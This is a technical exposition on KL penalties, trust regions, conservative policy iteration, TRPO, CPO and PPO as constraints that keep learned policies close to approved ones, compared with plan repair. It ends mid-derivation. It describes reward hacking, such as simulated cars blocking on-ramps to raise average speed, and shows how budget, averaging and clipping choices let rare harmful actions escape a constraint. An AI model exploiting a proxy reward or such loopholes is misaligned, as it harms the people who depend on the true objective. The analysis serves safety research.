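# KL penalties and trust regions as closeness constraints on learned policies, and what they imply for plan repair

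## Closeness constraints: the concepts and the measures

A closeness constraint limits how far a system's new behaviour may move from behaviour that somebody has tested or approved. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward, uses such constraints to keep training stable and to contain the damage from a badly chosen reward. Automated planning uses them when a plan breaks during execution and the planner has to replace the broken part.

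Suppose an executor, a system that carries out a plan a person has approved, is halfway through booking a trip when the airline cancels one flight. Its instructions are to restore a workable trip and to change as little as possible. It can replace the flight and leave the hotels and visits alone, or it can compute a new itinerary, which may be equally valid but share little with the one the traveller accepted. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on 375 repairable itineraries, each with one flight, hotel or attraction that had become unavailable. When full replanning succeeded, it changed about 6.6 items on average, while a method that repaired the existing plan changed one. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) had earlier compared repair with replanning from scratch, and *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different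 Flavors of Replanning* (2014) relates the 2006 paper's notion of stability to Kambhampati's "minimal perturbation planning" of 1990.

Developers can take a language model that already writes fluent, useful text and train it further on a reward, typically a score from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. Without a constraint, this training can produce text that scores well but reads as nonsense. So the developers subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on this kind of training (RLHF), describes a penalty based on KL divergence, defined below, as the most popular form and the one used in most implementations as of 2026.

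The two situations line up as follows.

| Plan repair | Policy training |
|---|---|
| Approved plan | Reference policy |
| Repair goal: a plan that passes the checks in the changed world | Proxy reward |
| What the approver wanted from the plan | True utility |
| Plan distance | Divergence |

This analogy still needs to be tested. A theorem about policies applies to plans only where its assumptions hold for plans, and the two columns already differ in form. Yuan and colleagues require feasibility and then prefer the feasible plan with the fewest edits. Reinforcement learning instead maximizes reward and limits or penalizes distance. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) comes closer to the reinforcement-learning form, since its agent reduces the value of the revised plan by a penalty proportional to plan distance.

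### Policies, returns and rewards

A state is the situation in which the system acts, and a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). An episode is one run from start to finish.

The return is the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, write the expected return of a policy π as

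$$\eta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t)\right],$$

where r is the reward in the state at time t and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The advantage of an action is the expected return from taking it now and following the policy afterwards, minus the expected return from following the policy all along. If a policy can expect 10 from some state, and one particular action followed by the usual policy yields 12, that action has an advantage of 2.

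The reward discussed so far is the proxy reward, which is the one the designers wrote down. True utility is what they want. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a designer who wants short commutes and rewards a few autonomous cars for the average speed of all vehicles. Under ordinary human driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. Under optimization, the autonomous cars learn to block the on-ramps, which speeds up highway traffic enough to raise the average but leaves drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely. This is called reward hacking, where the proxy reward rises while true utility stagnates or falls.

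### Three measures of distance

Let π₀ be the reference policy and π the new one, and compare them in a single state. The three common measures are

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)=\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi_0)=\tfrac12\sum_a|\pi(a)-\pi_0(a)|$$

$$\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0)=\sum_a \pi(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}-1\right)$$

KL divergence is the average log-ratio of new to reference probabilities, in nats when the logarithm is natural. Total variation is the amount of probability that has moved from some actions to others. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio rather than its logarithm.

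The differences are easy to see with only two actions, an ordinary one and a rare one. In this example, the new policy takes the rare action 10% of the time, while the reference policy's rate varies.

| Reference probability of the rare action | Total variation | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 1.06 | about 10,000 |
| 0 | 0.10 | infinite | infinite |

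Total variation is almost the same whether the action was uncommon or extremely rare. Between the first two rows, KL rises about sevenfold and chi-squared about 12,000-fold. As Laidlaw and colleagues explain, the KL penalty grows linearly in the log-ratio, while the chi-squared penalty grows exponentially.

Total variation's insensitivity is a serious defect for safety. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that when a designer limits total variation alone, the only actions whose probability rises are those that are optimal for the proxy reward, even if the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy. A small KL guarantees a small total variation, because the square of total variation never exceeds KL, but KL can be infinite even when total variation is small.

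KL also depends on which policy's probabilities weight the average. If the average is taken under the reference policy instead of the new one, KL is about 0.105 nats for both the one-in-a-million row and the row with probability zero. Schulman and colleagues measure their trust region in this direction, which suits their purpose but gives no special protection against actions the old policy never took.

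Plan distance, measured as a plain count of edits, behaves more like total variation than like KL. Replacing a hotel with a similar one counts as one edit, and so does replacing it with a booking that no reviewer would accept. An executor can't simply switch to KL, because an approved plan, read literally as a policy, gives each planned action probability one and everything else probability zero. Every repair is then at infinite KL from the plan. A usable KL would need a reference policy over repairs that estimates how likely a trusted planner would be to choose each one.

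### What a KL budget allows

A KL budget is a hard upper limit on the divergence. In the two-action case, with reference probability q and new probability p, the constraint for a budget of b nats is

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\le b.$$

Setting q to one in a million and solving for the largest permitted p gives these values.

| Budget (nats) | Largest permitted probability |
|---|---|
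| 0.01 | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 13.8 or more | 100% |

A limit of one nat lets the new policy take the action roughly 95,000 times as often as the reference policy does, and even 0.01 nat allows about 1,600 times as often. These increases are possible because the ratio p/q enters the first term of the inequality only through its logarithm, and the factor p in front keeps that term small as long as the action remains fairly uncommon in absolute terms. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) approximates the divergence as p ln(p/q) when p is small but much larger than q, which overstates the divergence in the table's 1-nat row by about 9%. Making an action certain produces a divergence of ln(1/q) nats, so a limit of b nats allows the new policy to make certain any action to which the reference policy gives a probability of at least e^−b, or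 about 1 in 22,000 for 10 nats.

If an action's reference probability is zero, however, any positive p makes the logarithm infinite, so the action's probability stays at zero under every finite budget. Cohen and colleagues regard this as the main advantage of KL over other measures, because outcomes that are impossible under the reference policy remain impossible. The property is strong but narrow in scope, because a reference policy learned from examples seldom rules anything out completely. The budget still permits actions to which such a policy assigns a probability of one in a million.

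### Four choices in setting the constraint

A designer can penalize a policy's divergence from the reference policy or cap it. With a penalty, training maximizes the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence; with a cap, it maximizes the expected reward while keeping the KL divergence below a limit. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) and *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) both present the penalty as the Lagrangian form of the capped problem, so that the two agree for a suitable β. But the suitable β depends on the reward, and nobody knows in advance how much reward the policy will find. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the optimum under a penalty as the reference policy tilted toward high-reward responses. When there are only two actions, the tilt multiplies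 the odds of the rare one by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is its extra reward over the other. An action that starts with a probability of one in a million ends up at about 2% if its extra reward is 10β, and at 99.8% if it is 20β.

Cohen and colleagues ran into this in practice. Once their agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the fixed penalty was too small to matter, and when they raised the penalty enough to prevent that, the agent never learned anything. They instead built a policy network whose total KL cannot exceed a set limit, and used limits of 10 and 20 nats. Schulman and colleagues preferred a cap for a different reason, which was that the penalty coefficient their theory prescribes would make each update very small. A compromise, which Kwa and colleagues describe as common, is to adjust β during training to hold KL near a target. Tewari also uses a penalty, applied to plan distance.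 He also considers a fixed penalty for re-review, which any change triggers, however small. The KL penalty has no equivalent, since a slight shift in probabilities barely increases it.

The anchor is the policy from which the designer measures closeness. In RLHF it is usually fixed. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes it as a frozen snapshot, typically taken after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and before any reinforcement learning. Trust-region methods measure from the current policy, so the anchor moves with every update. Small steps from a moving anchor can add up to a large change, because the KL divergence between the first and last policies can exceed the sum of the divergences between successive ones. For example, six updates, each within 0.01 nat of the policy before it, can raise the probability of the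 one-in-a-million action to about 13% if they all favor that action. The six steps total 0.06 nat, but the final policy is 1.4 nats from the starting one.

Some developers choose something in between. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that during long training runs the KL term may come to dominate the objective and updates shrink, so its method periodically resets the reference policy to a recent snapshot. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses resetting the reference at every outer iteration, and cites a variant that uses a running average of past parameters as the reference. The choice of reference also matters when an executor repairs the same plan several times, because five repairs, each one edit away from the last version, may leave a plan five edits away from the one a person approved.

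The period over which the designer adds up the divergence matters as much. For a language model, the KL divergence over a whole episode equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token, so a low average per token can hide a large total. Suppose the limit is 0.01 nat per step, an episode has 500 steps, and the same rare action is available at each step. The policy can then take that action with a probability of 0.16% at each step, which gives about a 54% chance that it happens at least once in the episode, compared with 0.05% under the reference policy. If a single occurrence is enough to cause harm, the per-step figure is close to useless. Cohen and colleagues also advise thinking in totals, because their agent used most of its KL budget early to switch into a simple pattern that then added almost no further divergence.

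The last choice is what to compare. Most methods compare the probabilities of actions. The alternative is to compare occupancy measures, which record how often each policy visits each state, or takes each action in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a simulated patient with diabetes. The new policy gives slightly less insulin at each decision than the reference policy, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range, into states that the reference policy rarely reaches. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but they can differ for an agent that acts over many steps. Similarly, replacing a flight in a travel plan is one edit, but if the new flight lands three hours later, the traveller misses a museum visit even though that part of the plan hasn't changed.

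### Two purposes of closeness

Designers want closeness for two reasons, and Kwa and colleagues state both. One is to keep estimates accurate while the policy is learning. The learner estimates advantages from data that the current policy collected, and those estimates become unreliable for a policy that behaves very differently. The objective that Schulman and colleagues optimize weights each state by how often the old policy visits it, as if the new policy would visit it just as often. The resulting error is negligible if the policy change is small enough. Improvement bounds, which began with conservative policy iteration (mixing a little of a new policy into the old one), specify how small the change has to be.

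The other purpose is to limit the damage from a wrong reward, which can occur even when the estimates are excellent. Kwa and colleagues observe that RLHF has accurate advantages but that its reward is always somewhat wrong, because the data are limited and the people who supply them have biases. The KL penalty keeps the policy near the range of text the reward model learned from, where the errors should be small. Kwa and colleagues cite experiments by Gao and colleagues in which performance on the true objective begins to fall once KL has grown too large. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* calls the KL term "a last-resort hedge", since training still maximizes the same faulty proxy, only over a smaller set of policies. The smaller set may not help much if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not rare enough. Kwa and colleagues prove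 that in this case some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence.

Keeping estimates accurate and containing reward errors call for different settings. A moving anchor is enough for accurate estimates, because each update brings fresh data from the new policy. Those data don't correct the reward, so a limit meant to contain reward errors has to measure distance from the region where there was reason to trust the reward, however long training lasts. Resetting the reference policy keeps updates stable but gives up part of that containment, because the penalty no longer counts the distance already covered. The distinction also helps with a current disagreement over whether the KL penalty is needed at all. Several teams have trained reasoning models without it, in one case with rewards from fixed rules, where there is no learned reward model to exploit. *Scaling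 Up RL* replies that the advice to drop the penalty often applies to models that have had no supervised fine-tuning, and that for a model already fine-tuned, the penalty still helps stability and keeps answers varied. Fixed rules can also be wrong, so the absence of a learned reward model weakens the case for containment but doesn't remove it.

Plan repair has a reason for closeness that policy training lacks, because other people have already acted on the plan. They have approved it, arranged their own work around it or promised things that depend on it. In Tewari's model, when computing a new plan takes no effort, only this reliance justifies keeping a worse plan. But the model assumes that the agent knows each plan's value. An executor whose checks can pass a faulty repair does not know this. It has the same reason to stay close as a language model trained on an imperfect reward, because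 its checks are most trustworthy near the plans that people have reviewed.

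## Conservative policy iteration: mixing a little of a new policy into the old one

In classical policy iteration, the learner repeatedly estimates how good each action is under the current policy, then switches to the greedy policy, which takes the highest-valued action in every state. Switching never makes the policy worse if the values are exact, but it can if they are approximate, as they are in large problems. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) proposed conservative policy iteration, which mixes a small share of the greedy policy into the current one instead of switching completely. They proved how much improvement a given share guarantees.

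### How a greedy update can make a policy worse

Kakade and Langford multiply all values by 1 − γ, so that a policy's value lies between 0 and R, the largest possible reward for a single step. Suppose the learner's estimate of each state's value is wrong by at most e. In any state, the greedy policy's value can then fall below the old policy's by as much as

$$\frac{2\gamma e}{1-\gamma}.$$

The factor of 2 appears because the learner may overrate the state that a bad action leads to and underrate the state that a good action leads to, each by e. The greedy policy can repeat this mistake at every step, and the discounted losses then add up to 1/(1 − γ) times the loss from one step. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, an error of 0.05 allows a loss of up to 0.9, which is most of the scale.

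That figure is an upper bound, and actual losses are usually smaller. In *Safe Policy Iteration*, Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues (2021) describe the typical pattern as rapid improvement in the first iterations before the policy gets stuck or oscillates. A greedy update can change the action in every state at once, so the new policy may spend its time in states the old one rarely reached, where the old policy's values are a poor guide.

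### The mixture update and the policy advantage

Conservative policy iteration replaces the switch with

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a|s) + \alpha\,\pi'(a|s),$$

where π is the old policy, π′ is the greedy one and α is between 0 and 1. At every step the system follows the greedy policy with probability α and the old policy otherwise.

Whether this helps depends on the policy advantage of π′, which is

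$$\mathbb{A} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}\left[A_\pi(s,a)\right].$$

Here d_π is the distribution of states that the old policy visits, with later visits counting for less, and A_π(s, a) is the advantage of action a in state s. The policy advantage is the average benefit of letting π′ choose one action, in a state the old policy visits, before the old policy resumes. The greedy policy can have a positive policy advantage without being better in every state. If it gains 0.2 in three quarters of the visited states and loses 0.2 in the rest, its policy advantage is 0.1.

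A full switch to π′ is guaranteed to improve the policy only if π′ chooses a better action in every state, but with a small α, a positive average advantage is enough. Kakade and Langford point out that the learner can then aim for a small average error over visited states, a much weaker requirement than a small error in the worst state.

### The improvement theorem

Let η be a policy's average value over its starting states, on the scale from 0 to R. Let M be the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that π′ has in any single state. For every α, Kakade and Langford prove that

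$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}})-\eta(\pi)\;\ge\;\frac{\alpha\,\mathbb{A}}{1-\gamma}\;-\;\frac{2\alpha^2\gamma M}{(1-\gamma)\,(1-\gamma(1-\alpha))}.$$

The first term, which is proportional to α, is the gain the system would make if it always took greedy actions in states drawn from the old policy's visits. The second term is a penalty for the possibility that earlier greedy actions have led the system to other states, where the greedy policy may do badly. For small α, the penalty is proportional to α squared, because it requires one greedy action that leads to an unfamiliar state and another once the system is there. Halving α halves the gain but cuts the penalty to about a quarter, so if the policy advantage is positive, some α is small enough to guarantee improvement.

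The proof starts from the performance difference lemma, an exact formula for the difference in value between any two policies. The difference equals 1/(1 − γ) times the average advantage of the new policy's actions over the states that the new policy visits. Each advantage is measured relative to the old policy. There is no data yet on the states the new policy visits, so the rest of the proof replaces them with states that the old policy visits.

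In any given state, the mixture's average advantage is α times that of π′, because the old policy has zero average advantage over itself. With probability (1 − α)^t, the system has taken no action from π′ before time t, so its state has the same distribution as under the old policy. Otherwise, it could be in any state. The average advantage of π′ can differ by at most 2M between the two cases, so the loss at time t from the change in state distribution is at most 2αM(1 − (1 − α)^t). Summing these bounds over time, with discounting, gives the penalty term.

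### The size of the step and the stopping rule

The learner doesn't know M, but M can't exceed R. Substituting R and simplifying the denominator gives a looser bound, αA/(1 − γ) − 2α²R/(1 − γ)², where A is the policy advantage. The best step under this bound, and the improvement it guarantees, are

$$\alpha=\frac{(1-\gamma)\mathbb{A}}{4R},\qquad \eta(\pi_{\text{new}})-\eta(\pi)\ge\frac{\mathbb{A}^2}{8R}.$$

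With A = 0.1, R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound becomes α − 200α². It is largest at α = 0.0025, where the guaranteed gain is 0.00125, or about a tenth of a percent of R.

| α | Gain term | Penalty term | Guaranteed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | +0.0008 |
| 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.00125 | +0.00125 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 |

A negative number in the last column doesn't mean that the policy gets worse, only that the bound no longer rules it out.

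The step is so small because the bound allows for the worst case, in which a single greedy action can lead to a state where π′ loses the maximum amount. With γ = 0.9, the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is ten steps. At α = 0.0025, the chance of a greedy action in those ten steps is about 2.5%, so the new policy nearly always acts like the old one. A longer horizon requires an even smaller step, 0.00025 at γ = 0.99. Kakade and Langford also mention a two-state example, left out of their paper, in which the bound is exact for every α. Proving that a larger step is safe therefore requires more information about the problem.

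Let ε be the most by which the greedy policy's advantage may fall short of the best available. In each round, the algorithm estimates the greedy policy's advantage over the current policy to within ε/3 and stops if the estimate is below 2ε/3. Otherwise the true advantage is at least ε/3, and an update raises the value by at least ε²/(72R). Since the value can't exceed R, the algorithm runs for at most 72R²/ε² rounds, or 7,200 for R = 1 and ε = 0.1. With high probability, every update improves the policy, and no policy has an advantage of 2ε or more over the final one.

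All of this concerns value averaged over a set of starting states that the designer chooses, and the learner must be able to restart from them. Kakade and Langford want these states spread widely, because a learner that starts in one place may never reach the states that matter. In one of their examples, an agent moving randomly along a chain needs about 10^15 steps to reach the goal. But an update that improves the average over the chosen states can lower the value from the states where the system will actually start, and Kakade and Langford say that in general the algorithm can't improve both at every update. An executor in the middle of a trip has one starting state and can restart only in a simulator.

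### What later work found

*Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014) compares conservative policy iteration with ordinary approximate policy iteration, which switches fully to the greedy policy each time. The conservative method's guarantee can be arbitrarily better. Both guarantees contain a constant that measures how much the states used for learning differ from the states that affect the result. For the conservative method, the constant covers only the states that an optimal policy visits, while for the full switch it covers states that any sequence of policies might reach, and it can be infinite.

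Conservative policy iteration can be much slower than the full switch. To reach an error of order ε, it may need a number of iterations that grows as 1/ε², compared with log(1/ε) for the full switch. When Scherrer ran the original algorithm on a problem with 100 states, it took several million iterations to stop, so he tested two faster versions instead, on about 800 randomly generated problems. One searched for a larger step at each iteration and usually converged in fewer than ten. The other used a fixed α of 0.1, which is 40 times the step in the example above. Both did significantly better than the full switch, which was also the most erratic method. This suggests that mixing helps well beyond the range in which the theorem applies, at least on small random problems. However, Scherrer's best performer doesn't mix policies. It makes full greedy steps, then follows the past policies in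 reverse order, and it has a guarantee similar to that of conservative policy iteration with far fewer iterations. Both methods have to store every policy they generate.

Metelli and colleagues justified larger steps by measuring two quantities that Kakade and Langford had set to their worst values. These are the difference between the target and current policies, averaged over visited states, and the range of the target's advantage across states. Suppose the two policies in the example choose different actions in half of the visited states, and the target's advantage ranges from 0 to 0.3. The step then rises from 0.0025 to about 0.037 and the guaranteed gain from 0.00125 to about 0.019, so both are roughly fifteen times as large. If the calculated step exceeds 1, the learner switches completely to the target policy. Another version of their algorithm chooses a separate α for each state and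 sets it to zero wherever the target policy is no better than the current one.

The mixture update also appears in robot learning. *Cyclic Policy Distillation* (2022) uses it because a policy that gets worse during training can endanger a physical robot, and *Progressive-Resolution Policy Distillation* (2024) draws on it for similar stability.

Neural networks and other function approximators estimate values for many states from shared parameters. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues, 2025) argues that the guarantees of conservative and safe policy iteration rely on accurate values for essentially every state and action, and that function approximation breaks this assumption. This criticism is strongest for implementations that calculate the policy advantage from learned values. Kakade and Langford's algorithm estimates it from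 fresh runs, so a poor approximator mainly makes the algorithm find fewer improvements and stop earlier. But those runs need restarts, which many applications don't allow.

Eshwar and colleagues propose value estimates that never exceed the true values and never decrease from one iteration to the next. Their conservative variant mixes policies as before, with a step that allows for approximation error. Their guarantee is weaker than Kakade and Langford's because a new policy's true value can drop below the old policy's, though not below the latest estimate. The method can also stagnate when the approximator can't represent a better estimate that meets the conditions. In their simulations on two 50-state problems, the original conservative method learned very slowly on one. Combining the new estimates with a full switch to the greedy policy gave the best average results, so in these tests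 better evaluation helped more than taking small steps.

### Wrong rewards and whole new plans

The theorem guarantees improvement in the reward the designer specified, even if that reward is only a proxy, because the advantages, the stopping rule and η all use it. For example, if the reward is average speed and autonomous cars can raise it by blocking on-ramps, a policy that does so would have a positive policy advantage, and the algorithm would mix in more of that behaviour at every round.

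A small α limits how fast this can do harm. If true utility also lies between 0 and R at each step, the performance difference lemma implies that one update can lower it by at most αR/(1 − γ). In the example this bound is 0.025, or twenty times the guaranteed gain in the proxy reward. But the anchor moves with each update, so losses can add up. Forty losses of that size would cover the whole scale, and the algorithm may run for thousands of rounds.

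Mixing also keeps the total variation distance between the old policy and the mixed policy to at most α in every state, though it does not limit the KL divergence. The mixed policy includes all of the new policy's behaviour, but at low probability.

The effect of that probability depends on how often the system draws between the two policies. Li, Huang and colleagues study two options in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023). In a step mixture, which Kakade and Langford use, the system draws again before every action. With α = 0.0025 and an episode of 500 steps, it has a 71% chance of taking at least one action from the new policy. In an episodic mixture, the system draws once per episode, so on average one episode in 400 follows the new policy throughout. Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, both of their methods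 keep the expected reward of every episode above a set threshold. However, that expectation is over the draw, so the guarantee doesn't separately cover an episode that has drawn the new policy.

For the trip with the cancelled flight, an episodic mixture would leave 399 travellers out of 400 with the original itinerary, including the cancelled flight, and give the last one a completely new itinerary. Yuan and colleagues measured an average of 6.6 changes for full replanning, so the expected plan distance would be under 0.02 edits, even though no traveller would have a slightly modified plan. Mixing presupposes an old policy that works, but a repair has to change the broken step with certainty and leave the other steps alone. The closest equivalent in this line of work is Metelli and colleagues' version with a separate α for each state, set to 1 at the broken step and 0 elsewhere. But the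 penalty in the bound they use for that version depends on the largest change in any one state, so completely changing one step gives the same penalty as completely changing all of them.

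## Trust regions: limiting each update by divergence from the current policy

Kakade and Langford's guarantee covers only mixtures of the current policy and a greedy one. Updating a neural network's parameters rarely produces such a mixture. Schulman and colleagues extended the guarantee to any pair of policies by replacing the mixing weight with the divergence between them. Each update in their algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), searches for the best policy within a set divergence of the current one.

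### Deriving the bound

The learner has data only on the states that the current policy π visits, so it estimates the return of a new policy π̃ with a surrogate:

$$L_\pi(\tilde\pi)=\eta(\pi)+\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi}\big[\bar A(s_t)\big],\qquad \bar A(s)=\sum_a\tilde\pi(a|s)A_\pi(s,a).$$

By the performance difference lemma, the true return η(π̃) has the same formula as the surrogate, but with states drawn from π̃ instead of π. The two have the same value and slope at the current policy, so a small enough step that raises the surrogate also raises the true return. The proof establishes a step size that is small enough.

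Let α be the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state, and ε the largest absolute advantage of any action. We can link the policies' random choices so that in any shared state they pick the same action with probability at least 1 − α. The average advantage of π over itself is zero, so only disagreements between the two policies can make Ā(s) nonzero. These occur with probability at most α and contribute at most 2ε each, so |Ā(s)| ≤ 2αε.

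The rest follows Kakade and Langford's proof. With probability at least (1 − α)^t the two policies are still in the same state at time t, and otherwise Ā can differ between their states by as much as 4αε. The surrogate's error at time t is therefore at most 4αε(1 − (1 − α)^t), and the discounted sum is at most

$$\frac{4\varepsilon\gamma\alpha^2}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma(1-\alpha))}\;\le\;\frac{4\varepsilon\gamma\alpha^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

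Since the square of total variation never exceeds KL, the result is

$$\eta(\tilde\pi)\;\ge\;L_\pi(\tilde\pi)-C\,\max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot|s)\big),\qquad C=\frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The right-hand side equals the true return when π̃ = π. If the advantages are exact, any policy that raises the right-hand side must also raise the true return, so repeatedly choosing such a policy produces a sequence whose true return never falls.

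With ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, C is 39,600. A KL of about 0.0000025 nats in a single state is then enough to cancel a surrogate gain of 0.1. Under that limit, the new policy can move at most about 0.11 percentage points of probability in any state. A sharper inequality between total variation and KL halves C, but the steps are still far too small for practical training.

### From the theorem to the algorithm

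TRPO departs from the theorem in several ways. It replaces the penalty with a cap, because Schulman and colleagues found it hard to choose a smaller penalty coefficient that worked reliably. It also limits the average KL over visited states instead of the largest, since a separate constraint for every state would be impractical. Finally, it solves each capped problem only approximately and estimates the advantages from sampled runs.

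Schulman and colleagues used a cap of 0.01 nats for their simulated robots. If every state reached that cap, the penalty term in the example above would be 396, and the original theorem would not rule out a large loss. The cap also applies only to the average over states, so a state that accounts for one visit in a thousand can have a KL of 10 nats. Because TRPO weights the divergence by the old policy's probabilities, 10 nats is enough for the new policy to give a probability of 99.995% to an action that the old policy never took.

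In experiments from 2015, TRPO learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk. A method with a fixed penalty in place of the cap managed the easier tasks but never learned to hop or walk forward. The experiments tested the maximum-KL cap only on balancing a pole on a cart, where it had a similar effect to the average-KL cap but learned somewhat more slowly. TRPO also learned seven Atari games from screen images, and one version outscored an earlier method, deep Q-learning, on four of them. Each Atari result came from a single run. TRPO usually improved steadily in these tests, which is evidence that the average-KL cap works on such problems but not proof that it will work on others.

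Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, recovered a weaker guarantee for the average cap. The current policy is always one of the permitted choices, with a surrogate gain of zero, so the policy the algorithm picks has a surrogate gain of at least zero. Any loss must come from the surrogate's error, and they prove that for a cap of δ this loss is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon'}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

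where ε′ is the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε′ = 1, the permitted loss is 1,400. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, the return itself can't exceed 100. The formula explains why shrinking the cap helps, but at ordinary settings it promises nothing.

### Adding explicit cost limits

A policy that stays near the current one can still be unsafe, because the current policy may already be close to doing something harmful. Achiam and colleagues therefore give the learner one or more cost functions besides the reward, each with a limit d on its expected discounted total. A robot might incur a cost of 1 for every step it spends in an unsafe area. Their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), maximizes the surrogate reward while keeping each estimated cost within its limit d and the new policy's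 average KL from the current policy within δ.

The cost estimate also uses states from the current policy, so it has the same kind of error as the surrogate reward. After an exact CPO update, the true expected cost is at most

$$d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where ε_C plays the role of ε′ for costs. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 0.01, the cost could exceed its limit by 14, on a scale where a robot that is unsafe at every step incurs 100. For a given ε_C, reducing the possible overshoot tenfold takes a cap a hundred times smaller. But the overshoots don't add up from one update to the next, because the algorithm measures every new policy against the same d rather than against the cost of the policy before it.

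Estimation errors can produce a policy that exceeds the cost limit by so much that no permitted update can bring it back within the limit. CPO then ignores the reward and takes a step that only reduces the cost. Achiam and colleagues also tightened the constraint by adding the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost.

"Constrained Policy Optimization" tested CPO on simulated agents. In one task, agents earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred a cost for leaving a narrower safe zone. In another, they earned reward for collecting apples and incurred a cost for hitting bombs. CPO kept the cost close to its limit throughout training, while TRPO, which optimized only the reward, far exceeded it. Subtracting the cost from the reward with a fixed weight worked poorly for a four-legged robot on the circle task. With a weight of 1, the robot incurred very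 large costs, and with a weight of 5, it avoided costs but never learned to earn reward.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) limits the average cost over episodes, so a rare episode can still go badly wrong. It also relies on a correctly specified cost function.

### Clipping in Proximal Policy Optimization

TRPO's updates are expensive for large networks. In 2017, Schulman and other co-authors proposed Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which drops the explicit divergence limit and changes the objective instead. For each sampled action, let r be its new probability divided by its old one, and A its estimated advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

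$$\min\big(rA,\;\mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-w,\,1+w)\,A\big),$$

where the clip function replaces r with the nearest value in the allowed range. With w = 0.2, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. If an action was better than average, raising its probability increases the objective until r reaches 1.2, and beyond that point there is nothing more to gain from this action. If it was worse than average, the incentive to lower its probability stops at 0.8. Taking the minimum keeps the incentive to correct an action whose probability has moved the wrong way.

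*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) showed that clipping doesn't strictly limit even the ratios. Clipping removes a sample's influence once its ratio leaves the range, but it doesn't pull the ratio back. Because all samples share the network's parameters, updates from other samples can push the ratio further out. In measurements over a million samples, the condition for this held for 25% to 45% of them, depending on the task. With w = 0.2, the largest ratios exceeded 4 on almost all tasks.

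Wang and colleagues also proved that the KL divergence can be infinite even when the sampled action's ratio stays within the clipping range. Suppose a policy chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the learner has sampled only the first. An update could leave the first action at 0.5 and move all of the third action's probability to the second. PPO checks only the first action's ratio, which is exactly 1, but the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one is infinite. For the same reason, PPO can miss changes to rare, dangerous actions. An action with a probability of one in a million has about a 1% chance of appearing in a batch of 10,000 samples, so PPO almost never checks its ratio.

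To fix this, Wang and colleagues reverse the incentive outside the allowed region, so that training pushes the policy back. They use the KL divergence instead of the ratio to decide when to reverse it. They report that this method learned faster and performed better than PPO on standard control tasks.

### Why the bound fails for long responses

Developers now use PPO and its variants to train language models, usually without discounting. Every token of a response then counts fully, and the response length T plays the role of 1/(1 − γ). Suppose the reward for a response is between 0 and 1, and α is the largest total variation between the current and updated policies at any token. The average advantage at a token is at most 2α. By token t, the distribution of the text so far has shifted by at most (t − 1)α. Together, these bounds limit the error to 4α²(t − 1) at that token and 2T(T − 1)α²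 over the whole response.

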